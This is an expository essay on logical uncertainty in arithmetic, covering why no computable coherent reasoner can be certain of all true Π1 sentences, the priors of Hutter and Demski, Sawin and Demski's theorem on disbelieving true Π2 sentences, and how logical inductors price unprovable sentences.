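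Garrabrant and colleagues state that computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold. The earlier argument that no program can find the truth values of all Π2 sentences in the limit doesn't prove this, because a coherent reasoner may be wrong about some Π2 sentences. A proof needs questions on which coherence and certainty about the true Π1 sentences together force the right answer.

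### Forcing an answer with a single Π1 sentence

Suppose a program outputs a sequence of assignments P_1, P_2, ... that converges to an assignment P, and that P is coherent with PA and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Then P also gives probability 1 to anything PA proves from true Π1 sentences, because a proof uses only finitely many of them and a finite conjunction of sentences with probability 1 has probability 1.

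Every true Σ2 sentence is among these consequences, because it follows from one of its instances, which is a true Π1 sentence. If a Σ2 sentence is false, all its instances are false and PA can refute each of them, but this doesn't give a refutation of the whole sentence. P may therefore give it a positive probability.

To get around this, the proof uses two sets of numbers, A and B, that have no members in common and that Σ2 formulas define. A number n is in A if some number x is an "A-witness" for n, and in B if some number x is a "B-witness" for n. For any particular n and x, "x is an A-witness for n" and "x is a B-witness for n" are Π1 sentences. Let R(n) be the sentence:

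There is an A-witness x for n, and no number from 0 to x is a B-witness for n.

The logician J. Barkley Rosser used a similar comparison in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Here it makes P certain of R(n) when n is in A, and certain that R(n) is false when n is in B:

- If n is in A, it has some A-witness k. "k is an A-witness for n" is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1. Since n isn't in B, none of the numbers from 0 to k is a B-witness, and PA can prove this by finding where each one fails. PA therefore proves R(n) from a single true Π1 sentence, and P(R(n)) = 1.
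- If n is in B, it has some B-witness m, and P gives "m is a B-witness for n" probability 1. None of the numbers from 0 to m is an A-witness, which PA can again prove. So any A-witness would have to be larger than m, and the B-witness m would come before it. PA therefore refutes R(n) from a single true Π1 sentence, and P(R(n)) = 0.

This holds even in nonstandard worlds. Such a world may contain a nonstandard A-witness for a member n of B, but that witness is larger than m, so R(n) is still false there. If n is in neither set, P(R(n)) can be anything from 0 to 1.

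The same method works one level lower, where A and B are Σ1 sets and PA needs no extra axioms. Putnam and Smullyan (1960) studied separations at that level in *Exact separation of recursively enumerable sets within theories*.

### What a halting oracle could do with the limit

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of the form "does this program ever halt on this input?" No program can do this. But a program that could consult a halting oracle would be able to estimate P(ψ) for any sentence ψ, as follows:

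1. Choose a stage s, starting with s = 1.
2. Write a program that searches for a later stage t at which P_t(ψ) differs from P_s(ψ) by more than 1/8, and that halts if it finds one.
3. Ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it does, increase s by 1 and go back to step 2.
4. If it doesn't, give P_s(ψ) as the estimate.

The procedure always finishes, because the outputs for ψ converge and so eventually stay within 1/8 of one another. The estimate is then within 1/8 of P(ψ), and a smaller fraction gives a more accurate estimate. Putnam states the general result that a program can decide a set in the limit exactly when a program with a halting oracle can decide it outright.

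Let S be the set of numbers n for which the procedure, applied to R(n), gives an estimate above 1/2. The estimate is at least 7/8 for every n in A and at most 1/8 for every n in B, so S contains all of A and none of B, and therefore separates them. Hence, if P exists, a program with a halting oracle can separate any two disjoint Σ2 sets.

### Two sets that the oracle cannot separate

Some pairs of Σ2 sets can't be separated in this way. Programs that may consult the oracle are finite texts, so we can number them. Let A be the set of numbers e such that program e, given e as input, halts with the answer "no", and let B be the set of those for which it halts with the answer "yes". No number is in both sets, since a program can't halt with two different answers on the same input.

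Suppose that a program d could separate A and B. It would answer "yes" for every number in some set S that contains all of A and none of B, and "no" for every other number. If it answered "yes" when given d, then d would be in B and therefore outside S, so the answer should have been "no". If it answered "no", then d would be in A and therefore in S, so the answer should have been "yes". So no such program exists.

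It remains to show that A and B are Σ2 sets. A program that halts queries the oracle only finitely many times, so one number x can code a complete record of the run. For each "halts" answer, the record can include the halting program's run as evidence. The "never halts" answers can't come with finite evidence, but together they amount to the single Π1 statement that none of the programs in question halts within y steps, for any number y. So program e, given e, halts with the answer "no" if and only if some record x passes these checks for every y, which is a Σ2 sentence. The same reasoning applies to "yes".

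No program with a halting oracle can separate A from B, so the assignment P can't exist. The sentences R(n) that cause the contradiction are equivalent to Σ2 sentences, so the conflict arises once a reasoner must assign coherent probabilities to sentences at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, even without sentences from higher levels.

### Settling for less than certainty

Asking for high confidence in true Π1 sentences rather than certainty doesn't help, because for each n in A or B the proof used only one true Π1 sentence. If P gave every true Π1 sentence a probability of at least 0.9, then P(R(n)) would be at least 0.9 for n in A and at most 0.1 for n in B. An estimate within 1/8 would be enough to distinguish the two cases, so the oracle could still separate the sets.

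In fact, a coherent assignment that a program can approximate can't give all true Π1 sentences a probability above any fixed positive number. To see why, let q be the greatest lower bound of their probabilities, and suppose that q is positive. Then some true Π1 sentence C has probability below 1.1q. For any other true Π1 sentence φ, "C and φ" is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence, so its probability is at least q. This gives

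P(φ | C) = P(C and φ)/P(C) > q/(1.1q) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

The conditional probabilities given C are coherent, and a program can approximate them by dividing its outputs for "C and φ" by its outputs for C. But they give every true Π1 sentence a probability above 0.9, which has just been ruled out. So q must be 0, which means that for any positive bound, some true Π1 sentence has a probability below it.

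The proof doesn't show that the true Π1 sentences left uncertain include any that mathematicians care about. For any finite list of true Π1 sentences, a program can approximate an assignment that gives them all probability 1, for instance by adding them to PA as axioms. Someone confident that PA is consistent can add that sentence this way. But the programmer has to know which sentences to add, and adding finitely many can't make the assignment certain of every true Π1 sentence.

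### Hutter's prior gives up computability

The prior of Hutter and colleagues is coherent and satisfies the Gaifman condition for every formula, so it isn't computably approximable. Conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic produces an assignment that is coherent with PA and gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. A program that approximated the prior could also approximate this conditional assignment by dividing one output by another, but the proof shows that no program can approximate such an assignment.

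The construction by Hutter and colleagues is not a practical method, because it has to determine which sentences are true in some separating world, and they note that no program can decide this. They suggest that even an incomplete or asymptotic method might be useful, and they leave approximating their prior as an open problem. If a program's guesses about these sentences always settled on the right answers, it could use them to approximate the prior, which the proof rules out. So no program can decide, even in the limit, which sentences are true in some separating world.

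The prior satisfies the condition for every formula, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define it once it is conditioned on arithmetic. Requiring the condition only for Π1 sentences makes the problem much easier, but no program can solve it even then.

Mercier and colleagues' construction of a coherent assignment still works if it starts from PA together with all true Π1 sentences. A halting oracle can recognise these axioms, because a Π1 sentence is true exactly when a search for a counterexample never halts. A program with the oracle can then revise its guesses as before, and they settle on a coherent assignment that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. An ordinary program can find each of the oracle's answers in the limit, so the assignment is a limit of limits. A single limit is not enough to meet the Π1 condition. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*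 (1975), which credits Gold and Putnam with the result about single limits, extends it to repeated limits and shows that each additional limit reaches one level higher in the hierarchy.

### Demski's prior gives up the Gaifman condition

The prior that Demski defined in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) keeps computable approximability and coherence. It comes from building a theory at random:

1. Start with an empty list of sentences.
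2. Draw a sentence from a random process that can produce any sentence but tends to favour short ones.
3. Add the sentence to the list if it is consistent with the sentences already there. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually joins the list. To make the prior coherent with PA, one can require each new sentence to be consistent with PA and the list together. A theorem of PA then never causes a contradiction, so with probability 1 the process eventually adds it. For any other sentence, either the sentence or its negation eventually joins, so the sentences added in each run make up a world.

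No program can carry out step 3 exactly, so Demski's approximation puts a time limit on each search for a contradiction. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program builds a random list of sentences, removing the newest whenever it finds a contradiction within the time limit, until the list contains A or its negation. It records which one appeared, increases the time limit and starts another list. Every contradiction can be found in a finite time, so undetected ones become rarer, and the proportion of lists containing A approaches the probability of A. A program that has no source of randomness could instead calculate the probabilities of the possible draws.

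This prior assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to every true Π1 sentence that PA can't prove. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so the process may draw it first, and the process never removes a sentence from the list. "PA is inconsistent" therefore has positive probability, even though each instance of "PA is consistent" has probability 1. By the same reasoning, every true Π1 sentence, including "PA is consistent", has positive probability, but these probabilities have no positive lower bound.

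Demski acknowledges that credence in a generalisation need not tend to 1 as a reasoner sees more and more of its instances. He says that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. The problem also affects predicates about which PA says nothing, such as "raven x is black". Consider the following sentence:

Some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1, and the smallest such number is the only x for which raven x is not black.

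This sentence is consistent with PA, so it has positive prior probability. It implies that ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on are all black, because PA proves that none of these standard numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1. It also implies that one raven is not black. However many of these ravens turn out to be black, none counts against the sentence, so credence in "all ravens are black" levels off below 1.

Demski expects the program's earlier outputs to look more like ordinary inductive reasoning. If a generalisation follows from the evidence but the program hasn't had time to find the proof, its credence in the generalisation will still tend to rise as more instances turn out to be true. He adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about how the approximation works.

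Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports a different problem, noticed by Paul Christiano, with how the prior learns from general information. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 statements are true, and no axiom connects the statements. It seems reasonable to give each one a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process tends to draw shorter statements first, and it is equally likely to draw a statement or its negation. About half of the early statements therefore come out false, so the process reaches the 10% limit on false statements after settling about 2 × 10^99 statements, and all the rest must be true. A short statement, such as one about a small number, therefore still has a probability of about 0.5.

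Changing how the process draws sentences might fix the problem in Hahn's example, which does not involve nonstandard worlds. A later version draws whole theories listed by random programs. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues, in an admittedly incomplete proof sketch, that this version still lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, a standard model of ideal prediction. But no choice of random process can make the prior satisfy the Gaifman condition for Π1 sentences while keeping it coherent and approximable by a program.

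### Relaxing coherence

A reasoner could also keep both computability and certainty about true Π1 sentences, as the simple rule does, and give up full coherence in the limit. But according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that even some weaker coherence properties force such a reasoner to give very low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences.

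## Why does such a reasoner come to disbelieve true Π2 sentences?

Will Sawin and Demski worked out their theorem at a July 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released their report, *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*, in December 2014. The theorem is about a program whose credence in every true Π1 sentence tends to 1 and whose credences have "some plausible coherence properties". According to the abstract, such a program must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences, meaning that for any positive number, some true Π2 sentence has a limiting probability below it.

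In informal discussions, people often change the theorem by calling the reasoner logically coherent without qualification and by saying that it gives some true Π2 sentence a probability of exactly 0. A proof shows how much each change matters.

### A sentence about the reasoner's own credence

An argument in the style of Gödel is enough to prove a theorem of this kind. Let a program output credence assignments P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, with every credence a fraction, so that comparing it with 1/100 is a simple calculation. Gödel's method yields a sentence V that PA proves equivalent to the following claim:

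For every m there is an n larger than m such that P_n(V) is below 1/100.

So V is true exactly when the program's credence in V is below 1/100 infinitely often. V is a Π2 sentence, like the earlier sentence about a program's endless guesses. For each number m, let W_m be the Π1 sentence "for every n larger than m, P_n(V) is at least 1/100".

Now suppose that V is false:

1. The credence in V is then below 1% only finitely often, so W_m is true for some m. Because a program computes the credences, W_m is a Π1 sentence.
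2. By Gaifman inductivity, the reasoner's credence in W_m tends to 1.
3. PA proves that W_m and V are not both true. Assume that whenever PA proves two sentences incompatible, the reasoner's credences in them add up to at most 1 in the limit. Its credence in V must then tend to 0. This is the only step that uses coherence.
4. The credence in V therefore drops below 1% after stage m, which makes W_m false and contradicts step 1.

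So V is true, and the reasoner's credence in it is below 1% infinitely often. If its credences converge, the limit for V is at most 1%. The same argument works for any positive threshold, which gives the arbitrarily low probabilities in Sawin and Demski's abstract.

Suppose that the reasoner holds its credence in V at 5% after stage m. Every later stage is then a successful check of W_m. Under the simple rule for Π1 sentences, its credence in W_m after 99 successes is 100/101. If the reasoner doesn't let the two credences add up to more than 1, its credence in V can be at most 1/101, just under 1%. The drop refutes W_m. It also verifies some new instances of V, so the reasoner might raise its credence in V again. But then the checks of W_m for a larger m start to succeed and push the credence back down. This cycle could repeat forever, unless the reasoner's credence in V settles at 1% or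 lower.

### From 1% to zero

One sentence can cover all the thresholds at once. Let Z be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to this claim:

For every k above 0 and every m, there is an n larger than m such that P_n(Z) is below 1/k.

If Z were false, there would be some k and m for which the sentence "for every n larger than m, P_n(Z) is at least 1/k" is true. This sentence is Π1, so the reasoner would become certain of it, and its credence in Z would tend to 0. The credence would then fall below 1/k for some n larger than m, which contradicts the sentence. So Z is true, and the reasoner's credence in Z gets arbitrarily close to 0. If the credences converge, their limit is 0.

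The last step requires the reasoner's credence in Z to converge. Otherwise, the credence could alternate between 0.9 and smaller and smaller fractions. Z would still be true, but the reasoner would never settle on disbelieving it.

The informal version is therefore right about probability 0, at least for a reasoner whose credences converge and satisfy the rule about incompatible pairs. This conclusion is stronger than the abstract's, because probabilities can all be positive without having a positive lower bound, as is the case for true Π1 sentences under Demski's prior.

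Requiring only high confidence in true Π1 sentences, rather than certainty, avoids probability 0 but not disbelief. Suppose the reasoner's credence in each true Π1 sentence eventually stays above 99.9%. If V were false, the reasoner's credence in V would fall to about 0.1% or less. This is below the 1% threshold, so V is true and its limiting probability is at most 1%. In general, a reasoner that eventually has at most δ doubt about each true Π1 sentence can still end up giving a true Π2 sentence a probability barely above δ.

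A Π2 sentence that could be true also gets probability 0 in Gaifman and Snir's theorem about coin tosses that follow arithmetical truth. But Sawin and Demski's theorem is about programs, and its sentences belong to arithmetic itself.

### How little coherence the argument needs

The argument uses only one coherence property, the rule about incompatible pairs. Garrabrant and colleagues, who cite Sawin and Demski's theorem, also describe its assumption as "a very weak form" of coherence in the limit.

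A program can satisfy both this rule and Gaifman inductivity. For example, it can give each Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 afterwards. It can give every other sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof in PA, and 1 afterwards. In the limit, only theorems of PA and true Π1 sentences have probability 1. These are all true, so no two are incompatible.

This program crudely disbelieves every true Π2 sentence that PA doesn't prove, giving probability 0 to both the sentence and its negation. A more sensible reasoner's credences in the two would add up to 1.

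But if we add this requirement for all sentences, no program can satisfy the assumptions. Suppose PA proves that A implies B. Then A and "not B" are incompatible, so a reasoner that is certain of A must give "not B" probability 0, and therefore B probability 1. The proof that no program can combine full coherence with certainty about true Π1 sentences needs only this result and the rule about incompatible pairs.

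The informal version of the theorem, which assumes full coherence, is therefore true only because no reasoner satisfies its assumptions. The theorem is informative about reasoners that obey some of the laws of probability but not others.

### Two readings of non-dogmatism

Cromwell's law, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues extend it to mathematics by demanding a basis in proof for such extreme credences. Conditioning does not allow a reasoner to revise a credence of 0 or 1. If a reasoner can revise one by other means, Garrabrant and colleagues object only if the credence gets stuck at 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof.

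On this strict reading, non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman inductivity, because Gaifman inductivity requires the reasoner to become certain that PA is consistent without a proof in PA. The conflict doesn't depend on computability or on how the reasoner's credences relate to one another. Accepting proofs from a stronger system, such as set theory, only moves the problem to a true Π1 sentence that the stronger system doesn't prove.

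A weaker reading forbids only assigning probability 0 to true sentences. It allows certainty that PA is consistent, because PA is consistent. A Gaifman inductive reasoner can meet this weaker condition. For example, the prior of Hutter and colleagues, once conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic, gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. Gaifman inductivity conflicts with the weaker condition only for a reasoner that a program can approximate, and proving the conflict requires the sentence Z and the rule about incompatible pairs.

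Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's theorem that computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and weak coherence cannot all hold together. Under the strict reading of non-dogmatism, which is closer to their wording, two of these demands already conflict without the theorem. Under the weaker reading, the conflict depends on all four. The difference between "arbitrarily low" and 0 also matters here, because a reasoner that gave every true sentence some positive probability would satisfy the weaker reading.

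The weaker reading better describes which errors do harm. If a sentence is true, a reasoner stuck at probability 0 on it is wrong forever, while one stuck at 1 never needs to change its mind. But a reasoner can't use the weaker reading as a guide, because it would have to know which sentences are true. It can follow the strict rule by checking whether it has a proof.

### Why it matters that the sentences are short

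A positive probability can still be too small to be useful. Hahn reports a stricter condition from another MIRI workshop, held in December 2013. A sentence of length l should have probability at least 2^(−l), unless coherence forces its probability to be 0. The purpose is to avoid giving a negligible probability to anything that might turn out to be true.

Taken literally, this condition also protects "PA is inconsistent". A reasoner that follows the rule about incompatible pairs therefore violates the condition as soon as it becomes certain that PA is consistent. The reasoner still violates the condition even if we apply it only to true sentences, because a few symbols are enough to write an extremely small threshold.

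For example, suppose V is 10,000 symbols long, most of which describe the program. Replacing the threshold 1/100 with 2^(−10^9) might lengthen V to 10,100 symbols. Hahn's condition then requires a probability of at least 2^(−10,100), but the diagonal argument limits the probability to 2^(−1,000,000,000).

The word "short" in Sawin and Demski's abstract is therefore important. Every coherent assignment that a program can approximate gives low probabilities to some true sentences, whether or not the reasoner is Gaifman-inductive. But Hahn observes that Demski's prior satisfies the condition on length, so under that prior only long true sentences can have tiny probabilities. A reasoner that becomes certain of all true Π1 sentences lacks this guarantee.

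### How serious is the fault?

V and Z are about the program's own output and are interesting only because of the problem they cause. The argument doesn't show that the reasoner disbelieves the twin prime conjecture or any other Π2 sentence mathematicians already cared about. A programmer who is confident of a particular Π2 sentence can make the program accept it. Doing this with V produces a different program, which is certain of V but has the same problem with another sentence.

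No reasoner's credence in its own version of V can converge to V's truth value, because V is false if the credence tends to 1 and true if it tends to 0. So uncertainty about V is not itself a fault. The problem with the Gaifman-inductive reasoner is that it assigns a credence of at most 1% to a true sentence, when a different kind of reasoner could come much closer to the truth.

A mixture of the kind that Mercier and colleagues describe shows how. Run their construction of a coherent assignment twice, once starting from V and once from "not V", and average the results with weights 0.02 and 0.98. Here V is the sentence about the mixture's own credences. The calculation goes as follows:

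- PA doesn't prove V. If it did, both runs would end up accepting V, so the mixture's credence would tend to 1 and V would be false. But PA proves no falsehoods.
- PA doesn't refute V either. If it did, the credence would tend to 0, and V would be true.
- Each run therefore keeps its starting assumption, and the credence in V settles at 0.02. This is above 1%, so V is false.

The mixture gives the false sentence V a probability of only 0.02. Some W_m is now a true Π1 sentence, and its probability is at most 0.98 because it is incompatible with V. If W_m comes early enough in the list of sentences that the construction goes through, its probability is exactly 0.98, and the mixture is within 0.02 of the truth about both V and W_m. The Gaifman-inductive reasoner does not allow a doubt of 0.02 about a true Π1 sentence, and its probability for its own V is wrong by at least 0.99.

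This comparison is a little unfair to the Gaifman-inductive reasoner, because the mixture must give very low probabilities to some other true Π1 sentences. But it shows that disbelief in V comes from requiring certainty about every true Π1 sentence, not merely from the fact that V is about the reasoner.

The disbelief is also awkward for a reasoner whose main virtue is supposed to be generalising from instances. For any k and m, "there is an n larger than m such that P_n(Z) is below 1/k" is a true Σ1 sentence, which the reasoner can prove by running its own program for long enough. If it becomes certain of what it proves, every finite conjunction of instances of Z eventually gets probability 1, but Z itself has probability 0. The two sides of the Gaifman equation for Z then differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

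A reasoner that becomes certain of every theorem of PA doesn't come to believe V by following the diagonal argument, because the argument's proof of V has a premise that PA can't prove. The premise, R, is that the reasoner is Gaifman-inductive and satisfies the rule about incompatible pairs. PA can express R and can prove that R implies V. If PA could also prove R, it would prove V, and the reasoner would have to give V both probability 1 and a probability of at most 1/100.

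The crude program described earlier shows where a proof of R fails. If PA were inconsistent, the program would eventually find proofs of all sentences and give probability 1 to incompatible ones. So PA cannot prove that the program obeys the rule about incompatible pairs, because it would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

If the reasoner respects the implication from R to V, its limiting probability for R is at most its probability for V, which is at most 1/100. Using Z in place of V lowers the limit to 0. So the reasoner is Gaifman-inductive and obeys the rule about incompatible pairs, but becomes certain that at least one of these is false.

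R is much less artificial than V or Z, since anyone who built such a program would want to know whether R was true. Disbelieving V may be a harmless oddity in a reasoner that only has to judge conjectures about primes, but it is a more serious fault in one that also has to judge how far to trust its own conclusions.

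## What do logical inductors do instead?

A logical inductor is a sequence of credences over sentences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce one. If PA doesn't prove a true Π1 sentence, a logical inductor's credence in it converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, which violates Gaifman inductivity. But for any bound that a program can compute, its credence that there is a counterexample below that bound converges to 0.

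### Credences as prices

In logical induction, each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.75 on a given day is a price of 75 cents, at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., one for each day.

The market receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

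A trader is a rule that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, given the prices up to and including that day. Traders must be efficient, which means that a program can compute the rule for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. If its orders vary continuously, a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

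Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the framework needs a way to value those shares. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything published by a given day. These are the plausible assignments for that day. Some of them contradict PA in ways that the published theorems don't yet reveal, but every assignment consistent with PA always remains plausible.

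A trader exploits the market if their net worth, taken over all days and all plausible assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader risks a limited amount and could make an unlimited profit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion (Definition 3.0.1 in the paper) if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader could lose 50 cents a day. Afterwards every share is worth $1 in all plausible assignments, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The market therefore can't keep this price.

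A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible assignment.

By Theorem 3.6.1, a program can produce a market that meets the criterion for any deductive process. Each day the program takes a growing list of traders, limits each to a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader's orders for day n would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true. Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market. The construction ensures that if any efficient trader exploited the market,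 the large trader would too, so no efficient trader does.

### The thirteenth desideratum

The paper lists 17 desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and Gaifman inductivity is Desideratum 13. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only Desideratum 1, that a program can compute the credences, and Desideratum 12, that nobody can exploit them in practice. They prove that formal versions of Desiderata 2 to 11 follow, including coherence in the limit, calibration and non-dogmatism.

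The algorithm doesn't meet Desideratum 13, Gaifman inductivity, and no modified version could meet it without giving up either computability or coherence in the limit. The algorithm also fails Desiderata 14 and 15, which are practical efficiency and directing effort at the questions that matter to a decision. These failures are of a different kind, because the algorithm isn't designed to choose which questions to work on.

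The incompatibility shows only that some true Π1 sentences must have limiting probability below 1. A logical inductor over PA assigns a limiting probability below 1 to every true Π1 sentence that PA doesn't prove, because of how the criterion values a trader's holdings.

### Why the price stays below $1

Let U be the sentence "PA is consistent". U is true, but PA doesn't prove it, so the deductive process never outputs U and a share in U never pays out.

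Suppose U costs 80 cents and a trader with $1 is sure it is true. The trader can buy 1.25 shares, for a profit of 25 cents if U is true. But a nonstandard world in which U is false always remains plausible, and in that world the shares are worthless and the trader is bankrupt. So the trader can't spend the profit on more shares. Buying a share every day with borrowed money wouldn't exploit the market either, because the possible losses would have no limit.

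The same trader could do much better with the instances of U. Suppose the market priced a new instance at 80 cents each time the trader had money to spend. PA proves every instance, so each purchase would eventually turn $1 into $1.25, which the trader could reinvest. After 31 rounds, the original dollar would have grown to about $1,000. The criterion therefore forces the prices of such instances towards $1, but not the price of U.

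Reselling shares of U doesn't provide the missing pressure. A trader who buys at 80 cents and sells at 90 makes 10 cents, but can't repeat this forever because the price converges (Theorem 4.1.1). If the price kept swinging between two fixed levels, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

Someone who believes the Gaifman condition might bet on it. Suppose U costs 90 cents and a long conjunction of its instances costs $1. The believer sells a share of the conjunction and buys a share of U, which leaves 10 cents. If U is true, the two shares are worth the same, so the believer keeps the 10 cents. But in a nonstandard world the believer owes $1 for the conjunction and holds a worthless share of U, for a net loss of 90 cents. Repeating the bet every day makes the possible loss unlimited, so the logical induction criterion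 allows this price gap, which the Gaifman condition forbids.

So far, the criterion merely fails to push the price of U up to $1. It also actively prevents the price from tending to $1. By Theorem 4.1.2, the limiting prices are coherent, so if the price of U tended to $1, the price of "not U" would tend to 0. A trader could then do the following:

1. Start with $1, wait until "not U" costs less than 50 cents, and buy one share.
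2. Wait until it costs less than 25 cents, and buy another.
3. Continue in the same way, buying one more share each time the price falls below half the previous threshold.

The trader spends less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 and so on, which adds up to $1. After ten purchases, the shares are worth $10 in a world where U is false, and after a thousand they are worth $1,000. Such a world is always plausible because PA doesn't prove U. The trader's net worth therefore never falls below −$1 but has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. Since a logical inductor can't be exploited, the price of "not U" can't tend to 0, and the price of U can't tend to $1. (This trader's orders jump at the thresholds. The full proof uses a trader whose orders change continuously.)

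The same argument works for any sentence. The limiting credence in a sentence is below 1 unless PA proves it and above 0 unless PA refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism (Theorem 4.6.2).

The trader betting on "not U" never collects anything, since U is true. It counts as exploiting the market only because the definition measures its profits under the most favourable plausible assignment. Changing the definition to count only worlds containing all true Π1 sentences would amount to having the deductive process publish those sentences, and no program can list them all.

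Non-dogmatism restricts only a logical inductor's credences in the limit. Theorem 4.6.1 states that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could give every sentence credence 0 on day 23. A logical inductor can therefore be certain of a sentence without proof temporarily, but not permanently.

Theorem 4.6.4 gives a rough idea of how much doubt must remain. Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence with prefix complexity κ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The sentence's limiting credence then lies between C × 2^(−κ) and 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sentence. If κ is 100, 2^(−κ) is about 10^(−30), so the theorem allows, but doesn't require, a credence extremely close to 1. Under the criterion, the limiting credence in U depends on the particular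 market.

A logical inductor must give some true Π1 sentences a very low limiting credence, as must any coherent assignment that a program can approximate. But Theorem 4.6.4 gives a lower bound, so only those with long descriptions can have extremely small credences.

### What a logical inductor still learns

Although the market never becomes certain of U, the criterion guarantees a good deal about its instances. The main result is Theorem 4.2.1, provability induction. Suppose a program can write down the nth sentence of a sequence in a time that grows no faster than a power of n, and PA proves every sentence in it. Then

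P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

where φ_n is the nth sentence and P_n(φ_n) is its credence on day n. If PA refutes every sentence in the sequence, the credence tends to 0 instead.

The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be extremely long. If the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent of profit and start again. The length of the wait doesn't matter, because the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

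Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although PA can't prove this in general. For each n, PA can prove "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. The nth of these sentences might take far more than n days to verify, but a logical inductor's credence in it on day n still tends to 1 as n grows. Theorem 4.2.3 implies that the largest amount by which this credence falls below 1 on any later day also tends to 0. The sentence "for every x, the output for x is 0, 1 or 2" is an unprovable Π1 sentence, so credence in it converges to a value below 1.

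*Logical Induction* compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, someone in Hardy's position would begin to trust new ones before checking them.

Theorem 4.9.2, belief in finitistic consistency, applies this to PA itself. It states that for any computable function f, the credence on day n in

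"no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols"

tends to 1. The function can grow extremely fast. Let f(n) be a tower of n twos, so that f(3) = 2^(2^2) = 16 and f(4) = 2^16 = 65,536. Then f(5) = 2^65,536 already has 19,729 digits. PA can prove each of these statements by going through all the strings of symbols up to that length, though nobody could ever carry out the proof for f(5). But the statement itself is short, because it can refer to f(n) by describing a program that computes it. The statements therefore form a sequence of theorems that is quick to write down, and provability induction applies.

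Theorem 4.10.3, learning not to anticipate halting, covers programs in general. Suppose an efficient procedure lists programs q_n and inputs y_n such that q_n never halts on y_n. Then, for any computable function f, the credence on day n in

"q_n halts on y_n within f(n) steps"

tends to 0. This holds even if PA can't prove that the programs never halt. "q_n never halts on y_n" is a Π1 sentence, and each instance says that the program hasn't halted after a particular number of steps. If PA can't prove the sentence, the limiting credence that the program eventually halts is positive, but the market stops expecting it to happen within any time that a program can compute.

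These results about true generalisations would be easy to obtain on their own. The simple rule from earlier, which raises the credence of a Π1 sentence after each successful check and drops it to 0 after a failure, could also be made to predict success within any bound. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that any algorithm that treats a theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy Theorem 4.9.2. But such an algorithm would also treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until it found the contradiction, which may take a very long time.

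A logical inductor does better than the simple rule on false generalisations. By Theorem 4.9.4, if an efficient procedure lists inconsistent theories, the credence on day n that the nth theory is consistent tends to 0, even if the shortest contradictions in these theories are far too long to find by day n. This follows from provability induction, because PA can prove that a theory is inconsistent by exhibiting the contradiction. The same holds for any efficiently listed sequence of false Π1 sentences. The simple rule can give each of these sentences a credence near 1 on the day when the logical inductor gives it a credence near 0.

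None of these theorems bounds how long a logical inductor takes to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it learns such patterns "in a timely manner", but this means only that the nth credence is accurate by day n once n is large enough, and n may have to be enormous. Mercier and colleagues object to credences that approach a limit at no known rate, and their objection still partly applies here. The theorems do answer some of it, though, because they restrict the market's credences on day n in sentences that nobody has yet settled, not only its eventual beliefs.

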